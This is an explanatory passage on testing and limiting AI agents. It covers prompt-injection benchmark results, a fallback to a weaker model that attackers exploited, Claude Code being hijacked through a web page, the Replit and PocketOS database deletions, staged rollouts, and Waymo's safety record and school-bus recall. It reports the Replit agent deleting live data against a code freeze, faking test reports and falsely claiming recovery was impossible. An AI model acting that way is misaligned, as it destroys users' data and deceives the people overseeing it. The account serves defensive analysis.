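One way to keep a test current is to collect attacks from the public. Gray Swan regularly runs competitions in which participants try to hijack leading models. It worked with AISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several developers to turn the results into a benchmark. The scenarios involve irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, deleting files or making unintended payments. Gray Swan removes duplicates and keeps the attacks that work on many different models.

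The benchmark had 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios when Anthropic reported on it in July 2026. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0 per cent chance of success against Opus 5. By September, after further competitions, Gray Swan had expanded the benchmark to 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, and the rate for Opus 5 had risen to 4.8 per cent. The September runs also handled some requests differently, but the new attacks are the most likely reason for the increase. Fable 5.1 had the lowest rate, at 1.0 per cent. The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2 per cent, and most others were between 24 and 53 per cent.

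Participants tailor their attacks to the models in the competition, so those models tend to do worse on the benchmark than models that weren't included. To make the comparison fairer, Anthropic reports only models that no competition had targeted. Every published attack success rate therefore comes from attacks designed for other models. A new model's rate will probably rise once people have had a few months to attack it.

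A company can use a fixed set of attacks for regression testing, but it needs fresh attacks to measure how well the agent resists current attackers. The refund shop should report the two results separately, because adding new attacks to the old set would make an unchanged agent appear to get worse.

### A safeguard that passes work to a weaker model

The September figures also showed an unexpected weakness in Anthropic's system. Its newer models have classifiers that screen for dangerous requests about hacking or biology. When a classifier blocks a request, the system can have an older model answer instead, often Opus 4.8, which is easier to hijack.

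In the browser test, attackers succeeded in 29 of 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 had taken over in 11 per cent of attempts, and that 20 of the 29 successes were among these. Attackers therefore succeeded in roughly 17 per cent of the attempts Opus 4.8 handled, compared with under 1 per cent of those Fable 5.1 handled alone. The attempts that trigger a handover may differ from the rest in other ways, so the older model might not explain the whole gap.

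In the coding tests, the stronger version of Shade succeeded in 56.87 per cent of its attempts on Fable 5.1, and every success came when the older model was answering. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and resisted the attack in all of them. Handing requests to the older model made no such difference on the Gray Swan benchmark, where both models rarely failed.

A safeguard against one danger had therefore increased exposure to another. Testing only the newer model would not have revealed this, nor would testing the system with requests that never triggered a handover. The shop's attack tests should include tickets likely to trigger one.

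### Why one success rate isn't enough

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the same formula as for catching a changed tool with repeated test requests. With a 1 per cent chance per attempt, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. According to Cross, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13 per cent of injections hidden in outside content. If each attempt independently had a 2.87 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have about a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts.

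Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can be badly wrong. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports how often attackers in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The table compares these figures with the formula's predictions.

| Attempts | Predicted from the first attempt | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
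| 100 | 99% | 63.0% |

The formula works fairly well for ten attempts but not for 100, probably because some situations are much harder to attack than others. Suppose that half of an agent's tasks are impossible to hijack and the other half give the attacker a 2 per cent chance each time. The average is still 1 per cent per attempt, but after 100 attempts the attacker will have succeeded in only 43 per cent of tasks, because more attempts don't help with the impossible ones. Resending a message that has already failed may also achieve little.

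Successful attacks were similarly concentrated in Anthropic's browser test. The 3.7 per cent attack success rate against Opus 5 in July came from 11 of the 129 environments, where about four attempts in ten succeeded. The average therefore describes hardly any of the environments, and a developer would learn more from studying those 11 than from watching the average.

An attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula predicts. If the chance of success starts at 1 per cent and rises steadily to 11 per cent by the hundredth attempt, at least one success is practically certain. If the chance stays at 1 per cent per attempt, blocking the attacker after 20 failures reduces the overall chance of a success from 63 per cent over 100 attempts to 18 per cent. Detecting failed attacks is therefore valuable in itself, although an attacker can get around a block by opening new accounts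 or using somebody else's website.

Reused attacks also change how the damage is spread. Suppose an attacker sends one message to a thousand agents, and each has a 1 per cent chance of following it. If the outcomes are independent, about ten agents will follow it. If the outcome depends entirely on the wording, there is a 99 per cent chance that none will and a 1 per cent chance that all thousand will. The expected number of victims is ten in both cases, but only in the second does the provider face a meaningful risk that all its customers are hit at once. Agents that share a model and a harness probably have correlated outcomes, which moves them toward the second case.

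A report on prompt injection should state the setting, the success rate for a single attempt, the rate after many attempts, and the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed. When the same model controlled a computer's screen, the success rate was 17.8 per cent on the first attempt and 78.6 per cent by the 200th, or 57.1 per cent by the 200th with safeguards. The last two figures match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, and Anthropic used 14 scenarios in its later screen-control tests. If these figures also come from 14 scenarios, each scenario accounts for about seven percentage points, and reporting the results to a tenth of a point is misleadingly precise.

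### Hardening the agent or limiting its permissions

OpenAI expects that prompt injection, like scams against people, will probably never be fully solved. The developer can keep training the agent to resist attacks, and the agent's owner can restrict what a hijacked agent can do. Both defenses have drawbacks, and they fail in different ways.

Continual hardening has a good record so far. In the same browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded about an eighth as often on Opus 5 as on Opus 4.8. Hardening benefits every customer, including those who never change a setting, and the agent remains useful. It also addresses harm that permissions can't prevent. For example, if an agent's job is to recommend a supplier, an injection can make it recommend the wrong one without any special access.

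A hardened agent resists the attacks that its developer has found or imagined, and the Opus 4.5 and Shade results show how suddenly its success rate can change when somebody finds better attacks. A firm limit on permissions works just as well against new attacks because it doesn't have to recognise them.

The shop can't predict how often attacks on its refund agent will succeed, but it can limit its losses by capping the size of each refund. Suppose the agent reads 500 hostile emails a year, and 1 per cent of them obtain the maximum refund. The five successes cost the shop $500 if the limit is $100 per refund, and $25,000 if the limit is $5,000. If a new kind of attack raises the success rate to 18 per cent, about what the stronger version of Shade achieved against Opus 5 with probes on, the annual loss becomes $9,000 under the lower limit and $450,000 under the higher one.

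For this to work, software outside the model has to enforce the limit. A system prompt instruction never to refund more than $100 is only text, which an injection may override. Some measures that look like limits depend on people's attention. Atlas had a "Watch Mode" meant to keep the user alert on sensitive sites, and OpenAI advises users to check confirmation requests carefully. A confirmation request is a weak last line of defence, since only 13.6 per cent of testers in Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code refused a dangerous command.

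Atlas's logged-out mode was a better limit, because an agent that isn't logged in to the user's accounts can't send email from them. OpenAI recommended it for any task that didn't need a login, but many of the most useful tasks need one. Administrators can also restrict Claude in Chrome to approved websites, which blocks many hostile pages, but an approved site may still contain comments, reviews or messages from strangers.

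Giving the agent narrower tasks takes less effort. OpenAI warns against requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because their breadth makes it easier for hidden text to steer the agent. The shop could go further by splitting the work between two agents. The first would read the customer's message and fill in a form with an order number and a reason chosen from a list. The second, with access to the refund tool, would see only the form. An attacker could still lie about a broken kettle, but couldn't pass free-form instructions to the second agent.

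Companies increasingly combine the two approaches. Microsoft, for example, marks untrusted text so the model can tell it apart, scans for attacks, and tries to limit the damage from those that succeed, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. For expensive or irreversible actions, restricting permissions should come first, because every published success rate depends on who was attacking. Hardening then reduces the harm an attacker can do within the permissions that remain.

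A case from the summer of 2026 shows the danger of treating a low attack success rate as a security boundary. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, reports that a researcher got Claude Code to run an attacker's code in up to 80 per cent of attempts, starting from a request to summarise a web page. Anthropic replied that the product was working as designed. Whether or not the behaviour counted as a fault, it could have exposed the passwords of an owner who had relied on the zero success rates in Anthropic's tests and left those passwords within Claude Code's reach. An owner who had given it access only to a disposable copy of a project would have lost little.

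## A coding agent with access to a live database: Replit, July 2025

An agent can do serious damage without any attacker. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a trial by Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything. He recovered the data, even though the agent had told him he couldn't.

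### Nine days of use

Replit's customers describe an app in ordinary language, and the agent writes the code and puts the app online. This is called vibe coding. Lemkin built his first prototype in a few hours. He wrote on SaaStr that the start was "amazing" but getting an app ready for commercial use was a different matter.

He then tried, without a programmer, to build a commercial app that would match company founders with executives. On the seventh day, he reported on SaaStr that he had spent $607.70 in three and a half days on top of his $25 monthly subscription. He called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used and gave the project a 50 per cent chance of success.

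TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* dates the first serious trouble to 17 July, the eighth day. Lemkin posted that the agent kept covering up bugs with fake data and reports and had lied about a test of the code. On the ninth day he found that the database was gone.

By then Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. According to SaaStr, he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, though Fortune (2025) describes this one as a protective measure. The freeze was only text in a conversation, and the agent could still run any command on the database. Lemkin also hadn't realised that the test and live versions of his app shared a database, so an agent with permission to change test data could change the live data too.

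### The agent's account and the evidence

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on 20 July that the agent had deleted data from the production database, which the live app used. Many of the other details in news reports come from the agent's own messages, which Lemkin posted as screenshots. The Tom's Hardware article *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze and deletes entire company* quotes several of them.

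| What the agent wrote | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| It had deleted the live database without permission | Masad confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable |
| The database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies | SaaStr repeats the figures but gives no separate count |
| It had destroyed months of work | Lemkin had been using the agent for nine days, and he recovered the data |
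| It had "panicked" when database queries came back empty | None beyond the agent's own messages |
| Nobody could restore the database | False, since Lemkin restored it |

The agent's widely reported claim that it "panicked" doesn't explain its actions. A language model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation, whether or not it matches the actual cause. A full trace would at least show which commands ran and what the database returned before them. The Stack (2025) points out that Lemkin didn't publish his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events. It also doubts that "production" is the right word for a project he had built so quickly. Masad promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem, according to NDTV (2025).

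The false statement about recovery could have done more lasting harm than the deletion, because a user who believed it might have given up on the data. SaaStr calls it a lie. Masad attributed it to the agent's lack of access to the right internal documents, which would make the statement a guess presented as fact. Replit's public quick-start guide already described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes, so Lemkin could have checked. He told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent instead of relying on it.

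### What Replit changed

Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones, improve its rollback system, give the agent better access to documentation and add a mode in which the agent could only plan. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a true code freeze.

The separation is the most important of these because it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. According to Replit's documentation as of December 2026, the agent can't modify the production database. For most apps it can read live data, but only from a copy. An agent that misread an empty query result today could still wreck the development database, but its commands would not reach the production one.

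Changes to the structure of the database can still reach the live version. If the agent deletes a column from the development database, Replit deletes it from the live database too when the user publishes the app. Replit first flags changes that could remove data, offers a test on a temporary copy, and waits for the user's approval. These precautions are sensible, but the approval step depends on the user paying attention, and people pay less attention after many harmless requests.

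The rule also covers only the production database that Replit manages. If an app's owner connects it to an outside database, the owner has to find out whether the agent can write to that database. Older apps had another weakness, because a copy made under the previous system kept using the original's database, as did the published versions of both. Replit didn't shut down these shared databases until June 2026, nearly a year after Masad's announcement.

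### PocketOS: a second deletion in 2026

An incident at PocketOS, another company, which makes software for car rental companies, shows how separation can fail. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model than the ones behind Replit's agent in 2025. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that a single command deleted the company's entire production database and its backups.

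PocketOS had separate environments, but the agent used an access token whose broad permissions covered both. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026), Crane blamed the cloud provider, Railway, more than the model. Railway's interface let a single call erase a storage volume without confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume as the live data. Railway at first indicated that it couldn't recover the data, but by 27 April it had restored it, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Railway also extended its policy of delaying deletions.

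PocketOS used different products, so the incident doesn't test Replit's own safeguards. But it shows that a company can't confirm separation by looking at a diagram of its systems. Somebody has to check what the agent could change or delete with each key it can find, including keys in old files. They should also check whether any of those keys can delete the backups.

### Why one success doesn't justify new permissions

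After the deletion, SaaStr advised that agents should start with minimal permissions and earn more by proving reliable. This is good advice if the agent proves reliable at the work that the new permission allows. Lemkin's quick prototype showed that Replit's agent could build an app, but not how it would treat records that somebody wanted to keep. Similarly, if the refund agent answered 10,000 questions about delivery dates while it had no ability to issue refunds, that record wouldn't show whether it would pay the right people.

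A permission can also become more dangerous without anyone extending it. Replit's agent could write to the database from the start, but this posed little risk until valuable data replaced the sample data. A company should therefore record what each permission gives access to and the evidence for granting it, and review the permission when either changes. The agent's faked reports on the eighth day were also a reason to cut its access before the ninth.

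### Changes that call for re-verification

Five common changes to an agent's work can make earlier evidence too weak to rely on.

An agent with write access can mistakenly change records that other people and programs rely on, while a read-only agent's mistakes produce wrong answers, which a person can ignore. Tests of an agent with write access should compare the whole database before and after each task, because the agent could issue a refund correctly and still damage another customer's order. They should also recreate the conditions of known accidents. For a coding agent, the team could declare a code freeze on a disposable copy of the database, make queries return no results, and see which commands the agent runs.

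Test data is usually complete and tidy, but live data may not be. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a system whose customer-profile service began to time out. The system fell back on old or default values in the correct format, and later steps approved requests they should have refused. The logs showed no failures. Pandey doesn't name the systems, so the examples show what can go wrong but not how often. The refund shop can test for this fault by giving its agent an out-of-date delivery status and checking whether it notices.

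When an agent runs unattended for longer, small error rates add up, as they do over repeated attacks. If each step independently has a 99 per cent chance of being right, a run of 100 steps has a 37 per cent chance of containing no mistakes. Agents sometimes correct their own mistakes, but errors can also spread. In another of Pandey's examples, the first step confused one client with a similar one. Each later step passed its own checks because it was consistent with the wrong client's profile, and the fault took several days to discover. Tests therefore have to cover whole runs of the new length.

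Suppose the refund agent proposes a wrong decision in 4 per cent of cases and staff catch three-quarters of them. Customers then see errors in 1 per cent of cases. If the shop removes the review because that rate is low, the rate will rise to 4 per cent, even though the agent hasn't changed. The shop needs to measure how often the agent's proposals are wrong before staff correct them.

Several agents that each work safely alone can be less safe as a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) traced much of the difference on software and consulting tasks to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems. Naming a safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, but group chats and mutual criticism didn't reliably help. If the shop splits refund work between an agent that reads messages and one that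 pays, it should state which agent must confirm the customer's identity, then test the pair together.

Where possible, a company should make these changes one at a time, so that it knows which one to reverse if the results get worse.

### How companies limited their agents in 2025

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) is the best account of how companies handle these choices. It draws on interviews with the teams behind 20 agents, 14 in full production and six in pilots. It also draws on a survey of 306 practitioners, and analyses the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use. The data are from April to November 2025.

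Most teams kept their agents under close control. In the survey, 68 per cent of the deployed agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 per cent ran for fewer than five. Of the 20 agents in the interviews, 16 followed a workflow people had laid out in advance. Only one could explore freely, and it did so in an isolated environment with strict automatic checks.

Several teams limited their agents' write access. One agent diagnosed faults in live services but could only write bug reports, which engineers then reviewed. Others made changes in an isolated copy first, and those changes had to pass rule-based checks before reaching the real system. Another had only the permissions of the employee using it. Teams also reported releasing agents to their own staff first, because mistakes there do less harm and an expert is close by. About half of the surveyed agents served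 mainly employees.

Seventy-four per cent of respondents relied on people to check the agent's work, and 52 per cent used a model as a judge, often alongside people. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark set and depended on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests instead. Some had good reasons, such as the scarcity of public data in regulated fields. Two teams spent months collecting and labelling their own data. But a team without saved test cases can't easily tell whether a new model or a new permission has made its agent worse. One team kept old models running beside new ones because upgrades could break its workflows.

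These percentages are rough. Only 60 people answered the question about steps, and only 31 answered the one about evaluation. Even if those 31 were a random sample, the true share relying on people could be anywhere from about 59 to 89 per cent. They weren't, since many came from the researchers' professional networks. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The ten-step limit may also be out of date, at least for coding, since experts' prompts to Claude Code typically set off more than ten actions.

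The study covers agents that reached deployment, so it can't show whether short runs and human checks made them succeed. Companies whose agents failed might have used the same precautions. The teams' reasons are still informative, because the teams chose these limits knowing they couldn't yet measure reliability well.

### Releasing a new permission in stages

A staged rollout gives the agent a new permission gradually, so that evidence can build up while the possible losses are still small. Suppose the refund agent can pay up to $100 and the shop wants to raise the limit to $500. Staff currently decide the claims between those amounts, about 200 a week. Before starting, the shop should write down the error rate it will accept, the errors that will stop the rollout at once (such as paying the wrong person), and who has the authority to stop it.

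The team replays 300 old claims through the agent on a copy of the order system and checks its answers against ones that staff have updated to the current policy. Some claims should have awkward features, such as duplicate orders or missing delivery dates. The team should also submit some claims through both the web form and the chat window, because Pandey describes an access-control system that decided identical requests differently depending on how they arrived. The agent moves to the next stage if its error rate is acceptable and it makes no serious mistakes. Even if there are no serious mistakes in 300 claims, their true rate could be as high as about 1 per cent.

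**Shadow operation.** The agent now receives current claims at the same time as staff, but the software records its refund commands without carrying them out. Staff decide each claim without seeing the agent's answer. When the two disagree, another employee judges which is right without knowing which decision is the agent's. Two weeks would produce about 400 comparisons. This stage can reveal faults in live data and changes in the mix of claims that the old cases missed. The agent should move on only if it makes no more errors than staff on the same claims and somebody has explained every serious disagreement. Shadow operation doesn't show how customers respond to the agent's questions, because staff still conduct the conversations.

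The shop then lets the agent decide a small live share of claims, chosen at random (5 per cent, or ten a week), and staff check every decision the same day. The shop can lose at most $5,000 a week. But evidence arrives slowly at this rate. An agent that gets 2 per cent of claims wrong has an 82 per cent chance of making no errors in the first week, and a 30 per cent chance of making none in six weeks. The live share can't replace the larger samples from the earlier stages, but it tests what they couldn't, such as whether the payment arrives, the ledger is correct and customers understand the decision.

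Some mistakes take time to appear, so the shop should wait until customers have had time to complain or dispute a payment before it widens the release. Pan and colleagues describe an insurance agent whose errors show up only later, as financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment.

If the live results are good, the agent's share can rise to 25 per cent, then 50, then 100, with a pause to examine the results at each step. Staff can gradually move from checking every decision to checking a sample. In Pan and colleagues' interviews, teams that used a model as a judge sent answers to experts when the model's confidence was low, and also checked a random sample of the rest. The random sample is essential because, in the Princeton tests, agents' stated confidence was often useless for picking out failures.

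Heavier use can cause errors. Pandey describes a decision system that skipped some data lookups when busy in order to answer on time. Its decisions got worse while response times and error counts looked normal. The shop should therefore compare the quality of decisions in its busiest hours with those made at quiet times, and keep the agent's share where it is if the busy-hour decisions are worse.

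**Rollback.** The shop must be able to take the permission back and repair what the agent did with it. Taking it back is quick if the old version and the $100 limit are ready to restore, and a person should be able to do this without the agent's help. Repairing the damage is harder, because customers may not return money they weren't owed. The shop can make this easier by holding refunds over $100 for a day before paying them, much as Railway delays deletions. Before the live stage begins, it should also practise restoring the order database from a backup that none of the agent's keys can delete. If the shop rolls back, it should add the claims that went wrong to the replay set and return the agent to the first stage.

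## Robotaxis: what miles on the road can prove

A company that releases an agent in stages gathers evidence slowly and usually keeps it private. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, publishes far more than most. Its cars count as AI agents because their software observes the road, then repeatedly chooses actions and carries them out. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had been in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. Yet in the autumn of 2025, they repeatedly drove past stopped school buses.

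### The comparison with human drivers

Operators of driverless cars in the US must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Waymo takes the crash counts on its public data hub from these reports and compares them with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts in this table are calculated from the hub's percentages and differences.

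| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |

The human figures come from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo leaves out freeways, where its mileage is still small. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense neighbourhoods. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. The average crash in police records involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's crashed cars with the number of human crashes would make Waymo's crash rate look nearly twice as high as it should.

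NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32 per cent of injury crashes, so Waymo raises its figure for the human injury crash rate. The estimate is national and may not fit every city, but without the correction the reduction in injury crashes would still be 74 per cent, down from 82.

Chance matters most for the serious crashes because there were only three. A count of three is compatible with a long-run average from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be between about 85 and 99 per cent, even if the benchmark is exactly right. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

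Waymo did this analysis itself, but it published the methods in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The reinsurance company Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found a similar pattern in liability claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than the overall driving population. It still had 86 and 90 per cent fewer than people driving recent models, so the age of other people's cars explains little of the difference. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids mileage estimates by comparing the mix of crash types. Its results are consistent with these findings, but its method can't measure how often crashes happen.

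The human average includes drivers who are drunk or looking at a phone, so beating it doesn't prove that Waymo beats a sober, attentive driver. To match police data, Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, such as one between two other drivers swerving to avoid it. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that have been mapped in advance. The benefit also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. But it had 88 rear-end injury crashes, nearly half of all its injury crashes, compared with 169 for humans.

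### The rule of three

An agent that has never failed may still fail occasionally. Suppose the refund agent completes n tasks without a failure, and each task independently has a probability p of failing. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with the record, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

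For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The rule of three implies that after 3,000 tasks without a failure, the shop can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than 0.1 per cent. The true rate may be much lower.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made the same calculation for deaths on American roads, which then occurred at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a driverless fleet would have to cover without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. If one death occurred, the 3 would become 4.74 and the distance would rise to 435 million miles.

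Waymo has now driven almost 275 million miles, but this doesn't settle whether its cars are as safe as human drivers. The calculation requires a record with no deaths, and the national death rate includes rural roads and freeways, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets. Showing that a fleet is ten times safer than human drivers would take 2.75 billion miles without a death.

The rule also applies to results for individual cities. Waymo (2025) left Atlanta out of its comparisons in September 2025 because it had driven too few miles there. By June 2026 the hub listed a 100 per cent reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, based on none in 8.6 million miles. The upper limit is 3 ÷ 8.6, or 0.35 per million miles, while the human rate is 0.22. The result is encouraging, but Waymo's true rate could still be higher than that of human drivers. In Los Angeles, where Waymo has driven 67.1 million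 miles without a serious crash, the limit is 0.045 and the human rate is 0.15, so the evidence there is much stronger.

### What the rule assumes

The rule assumes that future tasks will resemble past ones. If only 30 of the 3,000 refund tasks were damaged-goods claims, the limit for those claims is about 10 per cent, and if their share rose after Christmas, the overall limit of 0.1 per cent would no longer hold. Waymo's comparison similarly includes little or no driving in snow, because none of its cities gets much.

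The trials also have to be independent. If the 3,000 tasks were 100 tickets repeated 30 times, and the agent treats each ticket the same way every time, the shop has tested only 100 cases and the limit is 3 per cent. Driverless cars on different streets are not fully independent, because they share software and one faulty release can cause the same mistake across the whole fleet.

The limit also depends on how many of the failures the shop notices. If it detects a share d of them, a record of n tasks with no detected failures gives a limit of 3 ÷ (n × d). If half of the failures go unnoticed, 3,000 apparently clean tasks support a limit of 0.2 per cent instead of 0.1.

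Finally, the agent has to stay the same. If the shop changed the model after the first 2,700 tasks, the current version has completed only 300, and the limit based on those tasks alone is 1 per cent. Waymo's hub combines data from many software releases. The company says that splitting the data would weaken the statistics and that recent miles dominate the total. The first reason is becoming less convincing, because Waymo added about 90 million miles in its four largest markets in the first half of 2026. Human drivers would have had roughly 19 serious crashes and 350 injury crashes over that distance, which is enough to report six-month periods separately. Separate figures would make a recent decline in safety easier to see.

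### What old evidence is worth after a change

When the refund agent gets a new model, the shop could keep all, some, or none of the old record. The table shows the result of each choice if the old version completed 3,000 tasks without a failure and the new one has completed 300.

| Treatment of the old record | Calculation | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start again | 3 ÷ 300 | 1% |
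| Count each old task as half | 3 ÷ (300 + 1,500) | 0.17% |
| Carry everything over | 3 ÷ (300 + 3,000) | 0.09% |

Carrying over all the old evidence is justified only if the change can't have affected failures. Starting again seems cautious, but rebuilding the evidence can take years, and the company may want to change the agent again before that's done. Counting old tasks at half weight is a compromise, though nothing in the data shows that half is the right weight.

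Even an unchanged system's record supports less than people may expect. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that if an assessor starts with almost no opinion about a program's reliability and then sees it run for some period without failing, the assessor should give it only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. After an agent completes 3,000 refund tasks without failing, its chance of completing another 3,000 without failing is therefore about 50 per cent. To claim a higher chance, the assessor needs other evidence, such as knowledge of how the system works, and has to justify that evidence too.

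Starting again isn't always cautious, either. In *Some Conservative Stopping Rules for the Operational Testing of Safety-Critical Software* (1997), Littlewood and David Wright examined what should happen after safety-critical software fails a test and its developers fix the fault. One proposal was to treat the repaired program as new and repeat the original test. They showed that this can be too lenient, because it discards the failure along with the earlier successes. The failure is evidence that the developers make mistakes of this kind, and the repair may have introduced another.

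*On reliability assessment when a software-based system is replaced by a thought-to-be-better one* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) combines the old system's record with the assessor's confidence that the new one is an improvement. This makes doubt about the change an explicit part of the calculation, so other people can challenge it. Insurers have a related method called credibility weighting, which *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* applies to driverless cars whose operating conditions change.

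As a simple example, suppose the shop thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the new model has introduced a fault, and that otherwise failures are negligible. Without testing the new model, the shop can't be 95 per cent confident that it has no fault, however long the old record is. If the fault would affect 1 per cent of tasks, 300 clean tasks with the new model reduce the probability of a fault from 10 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. But if the fault would affect only one task in a thousand, the same 300 tasks reduce the probability only to 7.6 per cent. A short trial after an update can therefore make a common fault very unlikely, but it does much less to rule out a rare one.

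In their review of reliability engineering for AI, Pan and colleagues recommend recording every change and retesting whatever it affects. This is a sensible way to keep part of the old evidence, but it requires knowing what the change affects. When Waymo changed how its software predicted other road users' behaviour, its cars behaved differently at school buses.

The same question arises when a company moves to a new city. Across Waymo's five areas, its rate of injury crashes ranged from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human rate ranged from 1.95 to 6.71. Waymo's rate has therefore carried over fairly well. The percentage reduction has varied more, from 65 per cent in Los Angeles to 90 per cent in San Francisco, so a company shouldn't promise the next city the average reduction of 82 per cent. Five areas are also a small sample, however many miles each contributes. In a snowy city,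 experience of judging gaps in traffic may still help, but experience of braking on dry roads is less useful.

### The school-bus recall

In the US, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, submitted to NHTSA in December 2025, Waymo explained why its cars sometimes set off again too early. The software already had a feature for moving out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After the change, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and make the car drive on.

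Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. On 22 September, its monitoring detected a car that slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then continued while the stop arm was out. Waymo only later identified this as the first known case. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating an increase in such events. On 30 October Waymo decided to release a fix outside its normal schedule, and it updated the affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

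People outside the company were finding the violations too. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after media reports of a car passing a bus in Atlanta. The agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. Cameras on Austin's school buses recorded 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the software fault, so some of the violations may have had another cause.

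Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked the company whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo agreed to a recall but declined to suspend service, saying it believed its recent fixes were sufficient. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo owned them all and had already updated their software, so none had to visit a garage.

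The violations continued, and Education Week (2026) reports that the Austin district had documented 23 by late January. In School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*, an official describes supplying seven buses for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars, after which there were "another two or three violations".

One violation after the fix had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo car that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. Changing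 how the software weighs blocking other vehicles can't prevent a wrong answer from a person, so testing the software alone would have missed this failure.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether an earlier recall solved the problem. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query isn't a finding that the fix failed. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

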